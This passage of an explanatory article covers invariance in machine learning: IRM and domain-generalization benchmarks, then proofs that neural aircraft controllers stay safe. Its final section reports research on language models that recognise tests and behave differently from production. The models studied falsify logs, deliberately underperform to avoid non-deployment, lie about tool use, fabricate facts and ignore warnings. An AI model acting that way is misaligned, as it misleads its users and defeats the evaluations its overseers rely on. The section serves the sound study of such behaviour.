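| Ordinary training without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

IRM lost 17 points in training and gained 50 in the test. It learned to avoid using colour almost as well as a network trained on images without colour, although its training did not specify that colour was the problem.

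### The number of hospitals needed

Two environments were enough for the digits, but the theory requires many more. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that an invariance found in the training environments extends to all environments if the features are linear, the relation to the label is stable, and the training environments are numerous and varied enough. For d input variables and a representation with r independent features, the number needed is about d − r + d/r, which is 100 environments when d = 100 and r = 10. They call the result pessimistic, and could not prove a similar one for nonlinear networks.

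Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a sharper threshold for classification. In their model, each image mixes invariant features, whose relation to the label is the same in every hospital, with environmental features, whose relation to the label varies between hospitals. In the linear case, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor if there are more training hospitals than environmental features. If there are not, its solution relies on environmental features.

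To see how this happens, suppose stain darkness and image sharpness are equally noisy and both vary with the hospital. The table gives the average value of each for tumour patches. The averages for healthy patches are the same but with the opposite sign.

| Hospital | Darkness | Sharpness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (training) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B (training) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| C (new) | 1 | −2 | −1 |

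Neither feature alone has a stable relation to the label, but their sum has the same relation to it in hospitals A and B. IRM therefore does not exclude the sum, and including it reduces the training loss. The relation is reversed at hospital C. If C had been a training hospital, no combination of the two features would have met IRM's invariance condition.

By this count, the three training hospitals in Camelyon17 would be enough for at most two environmental features, but staining alone could account for more than two.

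Nonlinear networks can fail more severely. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that some predictor nearly satisfies the penalised objective and behaves almost exactly like the best invariant predictor on the training environments. In any environment far enough from those, however, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model, and its accuracy is close to zero if the relation between the environmental features and the label is reversed. The theorem doesn't show that training will find this predictor. It also applies to several alternatives to IRM that other researchers had proposed by then.

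### Problems with the practical penalty

IRMv1 can also fail when the full method would succeed. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced the coloured digits to two signals, shape and colour, and changed how often each is correct. Shape is correct 90% of the time everywhere, while colour is correct 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% in the test. They calculated the squared-error loss of each method's solution, assuming unlimited data.

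| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a single number for w | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

The simplified version does worse in the test than ordinary training. Its penalty measures only whether rescaling all outputs would reduce the loss, so errors in different outputs can cancel. When shape and colour both point to +1, the solution outputs 0.956, but the average label in the first training environment is 0.946. When shape points to +1 and colour to −1, it outputs 0.294, but the average label there is 0.385. The first output is too high and the second too low, and their effects on the derivative add up to zero. The errors also cancel in the second environment, so the penalty is zero even though the predictor uses colour.

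Arjovsky and colleagues had raised this possibility but did not resolve it. Kamath and colleagues add that IRM is very sensitive to sampling, because a predictor that is invariant in the whole population usually looks slightly non-invariant in a finite sample.

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) later tried to repair the method with a different penalty, and compared it with IRMv1 on coloured digits. On one version of the task, the new penalty reduced the test loss to 0.29, compared with 0.73 for ordinary training and 0.24 for an ideal reference model. IRMv1 reached 0.47 with one optimisation method and 0.69 with another. A model that gives both labels a probability of 50% for every image also has a loss of 0.69, and its predictions are perfectly invariant but useless. On a second version, the best result with the new penalty was 0.64, only slightly better than IRMv1's 0.69.

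*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) extends the idea to nonlinear settings, and *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) extends it to data without labels.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

IRM is one of many methods for domain generalization, which means predicting well on sources absent from the training data. Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, and Gulrajani suspected that published comparisons between these methods were unfair, because researchers used different data sets, networks and ways of choosing the final model. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test, DomainBed, with seven data sets, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing a model. Ordinary training, carefully implemented, matched or beat the best methods across all the data sets.

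The choice of model matters because settings such as λ have a large effect, and the developer has no labelled data from the new source to tune them on. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard an algorithm without a selection rule as incomplete. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) reports that DomainBed's published code and seeds did not reproduce its published results, because they led to different settings.

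WILDS independently supports the main finding. Koh and colleagues ran IRM, CORAL and Group DRO ten times each on Camelyon17. CORAL penalises differences between hospitals in the averages and correlations of the features, and Group DRO concentrates on the training hospital with the highest loss.

| Method | Known hospitals | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.2% | 84.9% | 70.3% |
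| IRM | 91.6% | 86.2% | 64.2% |
| CORAL | 95.4% | 86.2% | 59.5% |
| Group DRO | 93.7% | 85.5% | 68.4% |

IRM and CORAL did slightly better than ordinary training at the fourth hospital and worse at the fifth. IRM's six-point deficit at the fifth could partly be chance, since its accuracy there had a standard deviation of 8.1 points between runs. But it also did worse than ordinary training on seven of the other eight data sets where Koh and colleagues tried it. It did better on the eighth, and they attribute that gain to the extra weight their program gave a known minority group. For Camelyon17, the tuning procedure selected the smallest penalty available, so the results are little evidence of how IRM performs with a strong one.

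Koh and colleagues remain optimistic, partly because many WILDS data sets have far more training domains than earlier benchmarks, though Camelyon17 has only three.

### Guarantees for a new hospital

A guarantee for an unseen hospital requires that the hospital differ from the training hospitals only in ways that they differ from one another. If the three training hospitals vary in staining but all use the same scanner, their data contain no evidence about which features depend on the scanner. IRM would then treat a feature specific to that scanner as invariant. The relation between the invariant features and the label must also stay the same, but it could change if the new hospital has patients with a rare cancer that looks different under the microscope.

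Without such an assumption, any guarantee for unseen hospitals has to be statistical, and the sample size is the number of hospitals, not the number of patches. If a developer tests the model at hospitals drawn at random from those that might use it, and it is accurate enough at all of them, the exact formula behind the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the share of hospitals where it would fail. With two hospitals, the 95% upper bound is 78%, however many patches each one supplies. Lowering the bound to less than 5% requires 59 hospitals.

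## Proofs that an aircraft controller stays within safe limits

Engineers can combine equations for how an aircraft moves with bounds on a neural network's outputs to prove that the aircraft never leaves a set of safe states. This property, called forward invariance, is what control engineers mean by "invariance."

### Invariant sets

An invariant set is one that the system never leaves once inside. The proof only has to show that no single step leads out of the set, as with a program invariant.

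Suppose x measures how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line, and one second later the value is

x_next = 0.9x + u + w,

where u is the network's steering correction and w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. A verifier has proved, by bound propagation, that the network keeps u within ±0.05 whenever x is within ±1. The engineers assume that w is also within ±0.05. Then, for every x within ±1,

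|x_next| ≤ 0.9 × 1 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 1.00,

so the range from −1 to 1 is an invariant set.

If a gust reaches 0.08, the bound becomes 1.03 and the proof no longer applies, although its steps were correct. The aircraft could then leave the set and reach positions where nobody has checked the network's output, but it might stay inside if, for instance, the network always steers back towards the centre near the edge. A wider set may allow a new proof. If the network's limit on u also holds for every x within ±1.3, the bound is 0.9 × 1.3 + 0.05 + 0.08 = 1.30, so this larger range is invariant, which helps only if the runway is wide enough.

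### The ACAS Xu networks

Much of the research on verifying neural controllers has used prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers replaced the table with 45 small networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total.

The system has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It has a separate network for each combination of nine time values and five previous advisories, so each network takes only the other five inputs. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left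 or right (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

Developers had tested an earlier version in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot cover every input. *Reluplex* (Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) therefore introduced a verifier that searches for an input violating a given property. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear equations and inequalities. The verifier represents each ReLU's input and output as a pair of variables. It allows their values to violate the ReLU function temporarily, then corrects them. If it has to correct the same pair five times, it splits the problem into two cases by the sign of the ReLU's input. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough.

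The team checked ten properties. The table shows seven of them, with the total running time.

| Situation and required behaviour | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, timed out for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
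| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Both proved for 42 networks | 8 and 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right turn | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timed out for 1 network | – |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: "clear of conflict" or another weak left turn | False for 1 network | 11 hours |

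The solver proved the other three properties for one network each, in 5.5 to 50 hours.

The 35 counterexamples to the second property were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so the problem was in the specification. The counterexample to the last property was a real fault because the network's advice differed from the lookup table's, and the team planned to retrain the network. Katz and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot fully guarantee soundness because their solver uses floating-point arithmetic.

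Verification has become much faster since 2017, though the published timings for later aircraft studies are for different tasks. In 2019, a newer tool called ReluVal completed 52.5 million checks on a similar collision-avoidance system in 5.5 processor-hours, or about 0.4 milliseconds each. Among the proofs Reluplex had completed for 42 networks, even the quickest took an average of five minutes per network. But the 2019 networks had fewer than half as many hidden units, and each check covered only a tiny region of the input space, so better solvers account for only part of the difference.

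### From one decision to a whole flight

Each of the ten properties concerns a single decision by the network. A proof that the network orders a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left does not show that the aircraft turns in time. The network makes a new decision every second, and if it alternates between left and right turns, the aircraft flies almost straight on, even though each turn may look reasonable.

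A proof about the whole flight has to treat the controller and the aircraft together, as a closed loop. One way to do this is reachability analysis, which tracks every state the aircraft could be in. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the steps:

1. Divide the states into small cells, and mark those in which an encounter can begin.
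2. For each marked cell, use a verifier to find every advisory the network could give there.
3. Use the equations of motion to find all cells the aircraft could reach one second later.
4. Repeat from the new cells until a collision cell appears or the set of reachable cells stops changing.

If the set of reachable cells stops changing without including a collision, it is an invariant set, and the aircraft is safe as long as the assumptions hold. The method overestimates the reachable states because it assumes that any advisory possible somewhere in a cell is possible everywhere in it. The method can therefore prove safety, but a collision cell in the set does not prove that a real collision can happen.

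Julian and Kochenderfer applied the method to two systems of their own that resemble the ACAS X designs. The first advises the pilot to climb or descend, and they analyzed it for intruder aircraft in level flight. A near mid-air collision occurs when the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. For the proof, they assumed that the pilot responds to each advisory with an acceleration close to an expected value, such as 12.2 ft/s² for an advisory to climb. They then relaxed this assumption step by step.

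| Permitted deviation in acceleration | Smallest vertical separation when horizontal separation is lost | Safety proved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ft/s² | 390 ft | Yes |
| 2 ft/s² | 215 ft | Yes |
| 5 ft/s² | 101 ft | Yes |
| 6 ft/s² | 12 ft | No |

The deviation plays the same role as the gust in the small example. The proof covers only deviations up to a stated limit.

The proof also depended on how quickly pilots were assumed to respond. When they could take up to three seconds, the analysis found possible collisions because the network kept reversing its advice while the pilot was still following earlier advice. Preventing repeated reversals restored the proof.

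The second system gives turning advice for two aircraft flying at fixed speeds. The proof worked if both aircraft turned at exactly the expected rates, but it failed when this assumption was relaxed slightly. Networks retrained to alert earlier and more often were provably safe when turn rates deviated by up to 0.2 degrees per second. Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove safety with position errors of up to 5% of the distance to the intruder.

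#### Collisions in the ACAS Xu prototype

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyses the 45 ACAS Xu networks in a closed loop. It favours the system by assuming perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

The method works backwards from every possible near-collision. It computes which states could have led there one second earlier and keeps only those in which the network would have given the necessary advisory. If it eventually reaches a state in which the aircraft are still out of range of each other, it has found a complete flight that ends in a near-collision. To make the number of network inputs finite, the method rounds each state to a point on a grid and runs the network on that point.

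Within about a minute, it found near-collisions that also occurred without the rounding. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into the path. The properties proved about single decisions did not rule this out.

Bak and Tran could prove safety only when the system's own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. They found a collision at 964 feet per second, just below that range. The proof applies to the version of the system that rounds its inputs, so the developer would have to deploy that version for the guarantee to hold.

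They also measured how often random simulation would have found unsafe flights. When the altitude difference stayed at zero throughout an encounter, 1.5 million simulations found 17 unsafe flights on average. When the altitude difference changed during the encounter, the average was only 0.07, so about 93% of batches of 1.5 million simulations would have found none.

The method is also fast. Julian and Kochenderfer's analysis of their turning system, which used fixed speeds, had taken 227 processor-hours. For the same speeds, Bak and Tran proved their rounded system safe in about a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors, or at most 2.2 processor-hours, even though their networks were larger.

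### Barrier certificates and safe envelopes

Reachability analysis builds an invariant set step by step. A barrier certificate describes one with a formula. It is a function B of the state that satisfies three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x_next) ≤ 0 for every permitted disturbance.

Together, these conditions mean that the system never goes from a starting state to an unsafe one. In the runway example, B(x) = x² − 1 works if the aircraft starts within ±1 and every position outside that range is unsafe. The calculation that gave 1.00 checks the third condition, which fails when the gust reaches 0.08. In continuous time, B only has to be falling wherever it equals zero.

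The hard part is finding B. Researchers often train a second network to represent it, but a verifier then has to check the third condition for both networks and the equations of motion at once. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) reports that, for continuous time, such verification had not gone beyond simple linear controllers.

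One approach starts from a safe envelope, a rule specifying which actions are permitted in each state. Specialists have already proved such rules safe for some systems, without reference to neural networks. The verifier then only has to show that the network always chooses a permitted action while the system is in the rule's invariant set.

A simplified version of their cruise-control example shows how this works. A car is closing in on the car ahead at v = 10 metres per second, and its brakes can reduce this by b = 5 metres per second every second. It needs v²/2b = 10 metres to avoid a crash, so the state is safe if the gap is larger than that. Suppose the network decides once a second. At a gap of 25 metres it may wait, because the gap will still be 15 metres after one second. At 15 metres it must brake, because waiting would leave only 5 metres. "Brake at 15 metres" is a requirement on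 a single decision, but if the network is proved to meet every such requirement, the safe states form an invariant set and the car stays safe on a trip of any length. The proof assumes that the car ahead keeps a constant speed.

Teuber and colleagues applied this to networks with 270 ReLU units that advise pilots to climb or descend, using an existing envelope for collision avoidance. They considered only intruder aircraft in level flight and left out the "clear of conflict" advisory. The networks were provably safe when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend". For the other six previous advisories, the tool found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe inputs. In one case, the network advised a climb and then a descent, which led to a near-collision six seconds later. Even the two safe cases had counterexamples when the intruder was climbing or descending.

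Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues had earlier found thousands of unsafe advisories in another set of networks by comparing the networks with simplified safe regions (*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, 2019). *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (2020) proposes building the network so that it cannot give an advisory after which the aircraft can no longer be kept safe. This did not reduce accuracy in the paper's collision-avoidance experiment.

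### Steering from camera images

The collision-avoidance networks receive a few numbers, such as distance and speed, but a controller that steers by camera receives an image. No equation gives the image the camera will record at each position, so in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a second network that generates images.

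Their controller keeps a small aircraft near the centre of a runway while it taxis at 5 metres per second. From an image taken by a camera on the wing, the network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

The "true" images in the study came from a flight simulator, not a camera. The team took 10,000 of them along a 200-metre stretch of runway, reduced each to 8 × 16 grey pixels, and used them to train a generator that produces a runway image from p, θ and two extra numbers. The extra numbers account for differences between images taken at the same p and θ, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible.

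Joining the generator to the controller gives one network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. Katz and colleagues divided the possible values of p and θ into 16,384 cells and computed the range of steering angles for each. They then used the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could reach next.

The analysis proved two results for the images that the generator can produce:

- From any position on the runway, the aircraft stays on it if the initial heading error is reasonably small. The result was inconclusive near the edges when the aircraft pointed outwards, probably because it has no time to turn.
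- From any position on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. This region is an invariant set.

#### The gap between generated and real images

The proof does not cover images that the generator cannot produce, even those that differ only slightly from ones it can. Katz and colleagues therefore computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. A distance of 1 is equivalent to changing one pixel from black to white. The share of training images within a chosen distance measures recall, or how much of the training data the generator covers.

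The measure was useful for comparing the two candidate generators. One produced almost only images of the gaps between the dashes on the centre line, and it scored worse. But the measure uses the training images, so it does not cover rain, darkness or another runway. The team also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator often produced flawed images near the limits. The narrower range made the proof easier but excluded some images from it. The team reports that this did not significantly reduce recall.

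A small distance between images gives a guarantee only if the controller also responds almost identically to images that close together. Proving that it does would require a local robustness certificate around every generated image. Katz and colleagues left the combination of generated images and pixel noise to future work, along with other weather conditions and times of day.

Later research has made the method more scalable, but the gap remains. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists the simplifications that made the taxiing proof possible. The team reduced each colour image from 200 × 360 pixels, or 216,000 numbers, to 128 numbers. It also replaced its first generator with a smaller network that imitates it, which adds another approximation. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) reports that there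 is still no established way to describe mathematically the range of real images a controller may receive.

### EASA's guidance on machine learning

An applicant who relies on such a proof has to convince a regulator that the proof's assumptions will hold in service. The most detailed European guidance is the Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Issue 02, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them under supervision. The latest version, Proposed Issue 03, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate without a human present. EASA (2026) released it in June 2026 for comments until 12 August.

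In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, which still describes Issue 03 as proposed, EASA (2026) says that the applicant needs evidence that the system performs safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. It suggests that authorities ask applicants:

- what the boundaries of the intended operational domain are, and what the system should not be used for
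- whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions
- how the applicant will detect and manage declining performance, data drift (gradual changes in the inputs), misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment

For the taxiing controller, the operational domain would have to specify the runway, weather, lighting and taxi speed. Monitoring would have to detect when the camera records something outside that domain.

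These questions are non-binding guidance. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026) reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, will apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives developers only limited help in turning assumptions about the whole system into requirements for its machine-learning part. The developer has to define the domain of the whole system, then the narrower conditions under which the machine-learning part must work, then the networks themselves, and keep all three consistent. Verification requires translating conditions a pilot might understand, such as "daylight, dry runway", into a defined set of images.

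## Language models in safety tests and in production

Before releasing a language model, developers test it for dangerous or dishonest behaviour. The results are a good guide to real use ("production") only if the model's behaviour does not depend on whether someone is testing it. The transformation T would change the setting from a test to production while keeping the request, files and tools the same.

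A model's replies can vary even when the prompt stays the same, so the property compares rates. If a model ignores a warning in a share p_test of test cases and p_prod of matching production cases, the specification requires

|p_test − p_prod| ≤ ε.

A model that ignores every warning in both settings satisfies this, so developers need the rates themselves as well as the gap.

### The limits of held-out tests

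Suppose a model recognises every test and behaves perfectly in it, but misbehaves in 5% of real conversations. A developer who runs 10,000 held-out test cases will find no failures and, by the 3/n rule, will put the failure rate below 0.03%. That bound is correct for the test distribution, but the failure rate in production is more than 160 times as high. Running more test cases does not help, because they all contain the cue that changes the model's behaviour. The held-out score cannot distinguish this model from one that always behaves well, just as equal scores could not distinguish tumour detectors that relied on different features.

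A simple formula shows what the gap depends on. Let d be the share of test cases that the model takes for tests, and e the share of production cases that it takes for tests. Let a be its rate of misbehaviour when it thinks it is in a test, and b the rate when it does not. Then

p_test = da + (1 − d)b and p_prod = ea + (1 − e)b, so p_prod − p_test = (d − e)(b − a).

With d = 0.8, e = 0.1, a = 1% and b = 5%, the model misbehaves in 1.8% of tests and 4.6% of production cases. The gap disappears if the model classifies tests and production cases as tests equally often (d = e), or if it misbehaves equally often under either classification (a = b). If a is larger than b, tests make the model look worse than it is. The formula assumes that the test and production cases are otherwise alike, which is hard to arrange.

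### Detecting a test, mentioning it and acting on it

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model may be able to detect a test without mentioning it, and its behavior may stay the same even when it does mention the test.

Detection is the easiest of these to measure because a researcher can show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine models and 1,000 transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. All nine models too often mistook real conversations for tests.

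Researchers read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to see whether the model mentions the test. They also look for reasoning about grading, rewards or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, which OpenAI called "metagaming" in March 2026. For example, a model told not to use code for its intermediate calculations reasoned that someone might inspect the conversation and see the code. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in a test, and its guess about the grading can be wrong.

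Williams, Sheahan and colleagues applied all three measures to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The second column shows how often a separate copy of the model classified the transcript as a test when asked. The last two columns show how often the original reasoning mentioned a test of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) and how often it included metagaming.

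| Source | Classified as a test | Alignment test mentioned | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

Scheming tests measure whether a model secretly works against its instructions, and reward hacking tests measure whether it earns a good grade without doing the task. Nearly all of the 26.80% comes from one large test about sabotaging safety research. In eight of the 15 scheming tests, the model never mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning, although the separate copy recognised at least 99.6% of the transcripts as tests. So a chain of thought that never mentions a test is poor evidence that the model could not recognise one.

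The detection figures have the opposite weakness, because the separate copy knew to look for signs of a test, and a model busy with a task may not notice them. The copy's reasoning suggests it relied mainly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. Many of its false alarms were real conversations in which users were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

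Metagaming can increase without training on safety tests. One stage of training for OpenAI's o3 aimed only to improve the model's abilities. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming also rose in tasks where the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

Metagaming alone does not show whether a model will behave well. OpenAI compared the o3 model at the end of that stage with the version it released. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. Another test checks whether the model deliberately answers badly after learning that a high score will prevent its deployment. In that test, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI could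 not yet tell whether the improvement in the first test meant that the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or that it had stopped writing its metagaming down.

### Deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues tried to make tests indistinguishable from production by building them out of real conversations. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of conversations between users and the current model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
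2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Measure how often each known kind occurs, and use that rate as the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, measure the same rates in real conversations and compare.

The study covers four releases, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and analyses about 1.3 million real conversations. The team used about 700,000 of these, all with GPT-5.4, to check its forecasts. The sample leaves out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

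A language model graded the last reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or harmful treatment of users, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished an unfinished task.

The team registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until the next day, so both sets were blinded.

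#### Accuracy of the forecasts

Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour type and model release, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easier to achieve when rates vary widely. In GPT-5.4's conversations, the rates ranged from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, so a forecast can correlate well with them just by ranking the types of misbehaviour roughly by frequency. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

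Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is harder. On this task, the simulation was compared with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had caused misbehaviour in earlier models and that covers only nine kinds of disallowed content. Over three releases, the rates for those nine kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of 27 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these 13 changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts predicted seven (54%). Three of the six changes that Challenging Prompts missed were for extremism, where its prompts produced no failures in any model and so gave no direction. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

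The simulation's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. They were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but their average score, based on the probability each forecast gave to the observed count, was no better (p = 0.66). The simulation had the smaller error for eight of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, so this advantage is hard to use before a release.

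Three kinds of misbehaviour had the largest effect on the average score. The table gives their rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation accurately forecast that the rate of lying about tools would triple, but its error for fabricated facts slightly more than cancelled this gain in the average. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast a large fall in this behavior, but the rate more than tripled and ended up 21 times higher than forecast. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

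Calculator hacking was also the only significant new misbehaviour that the team knew of in ChatGPT across these releases. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team later found that a simulation would have revealed it before that release. This shows the method working only once, on a fairly common behaviour. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations. The team concludes that no new kind occurs in more than about 0.003% of replies, assuming that the audit detects every kind that appears at least ten times in the sample.

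#### Sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations changed after the release, or because the simulation did not reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write replies twice, once in conversations users had had with GPT-5.2 and once in conversations they had had with GPT-5.4. They then made two comparisons:

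- The simulated rates in the old and new conversations differ only because the conversations changed.
- The simulated rate in the new conversations and the actual rate differ only because the simulated environment was imperfect.

The ratio of the forecast to the actual rate is the product of these two ratios. For example, suppose the simulated rate is 10 in the old conversations and 20 in the new ones, and the actual rate is 60. The changed conversations account for a factor of two and the environment for a factor of three, so the forecast is one sixth of the actual rate. The two errors can partly cancel if one raises the forecast and the other lowers it.

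The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated the simulated replies differently from the production system, and has since corrected that software. A developer can divide the errors this way only after release, because the calculation requires conversations with the new model.

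The conversations may change more when a new model can do new things. The four releases were similar products, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

#### Recognition of simulated conversations

The simulation largely succeeded in making d equal to e for chat. The separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones. The model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 0.007% of simulated conversations and 0.018% of real ones. Metagaming occurred in 0.076% of simulated conversations and 0.12% of real ones.

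Agents are harder to simulate because their work depends on files, networks and other programs. An unreleased model could cause real damage if it acted on live systems, so another language model has to invent the results of its actions. The team tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's programming agent. A judge saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had no special help, and 49.5% of the time when that model could use the original record, a copy of the code, a database of past results and read-only network access. Guessing would give 50%.

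Researchers outside the company don't have its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better.

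Simulations are still likely to miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in 1 million simulated conversations is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%.

### Respecting warnings

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond when they meet a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. For each of six models, they compared how often it responded properly in tests and in similar production situations. According to the news site Infobae, the production cases came from de-identified Codex records.

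All six models responded properly less often in the test than in production, with gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. This is the reverse of a common fear, that models behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. A developer who took the test results at face value would have overestimated how often these models ignore warnings in production.

Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5% of production cases. Overall, 46.1% of attempts succeeded, but the rate varied with the purpose the model inferred for the test. It was 61.3% when the model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% when it inferred that the aim was to resist prompt injection.

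Prompt injection is an attack that hides malicious instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page or a file. An agent that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction will presumably treat ignoring the warning as the correct response.

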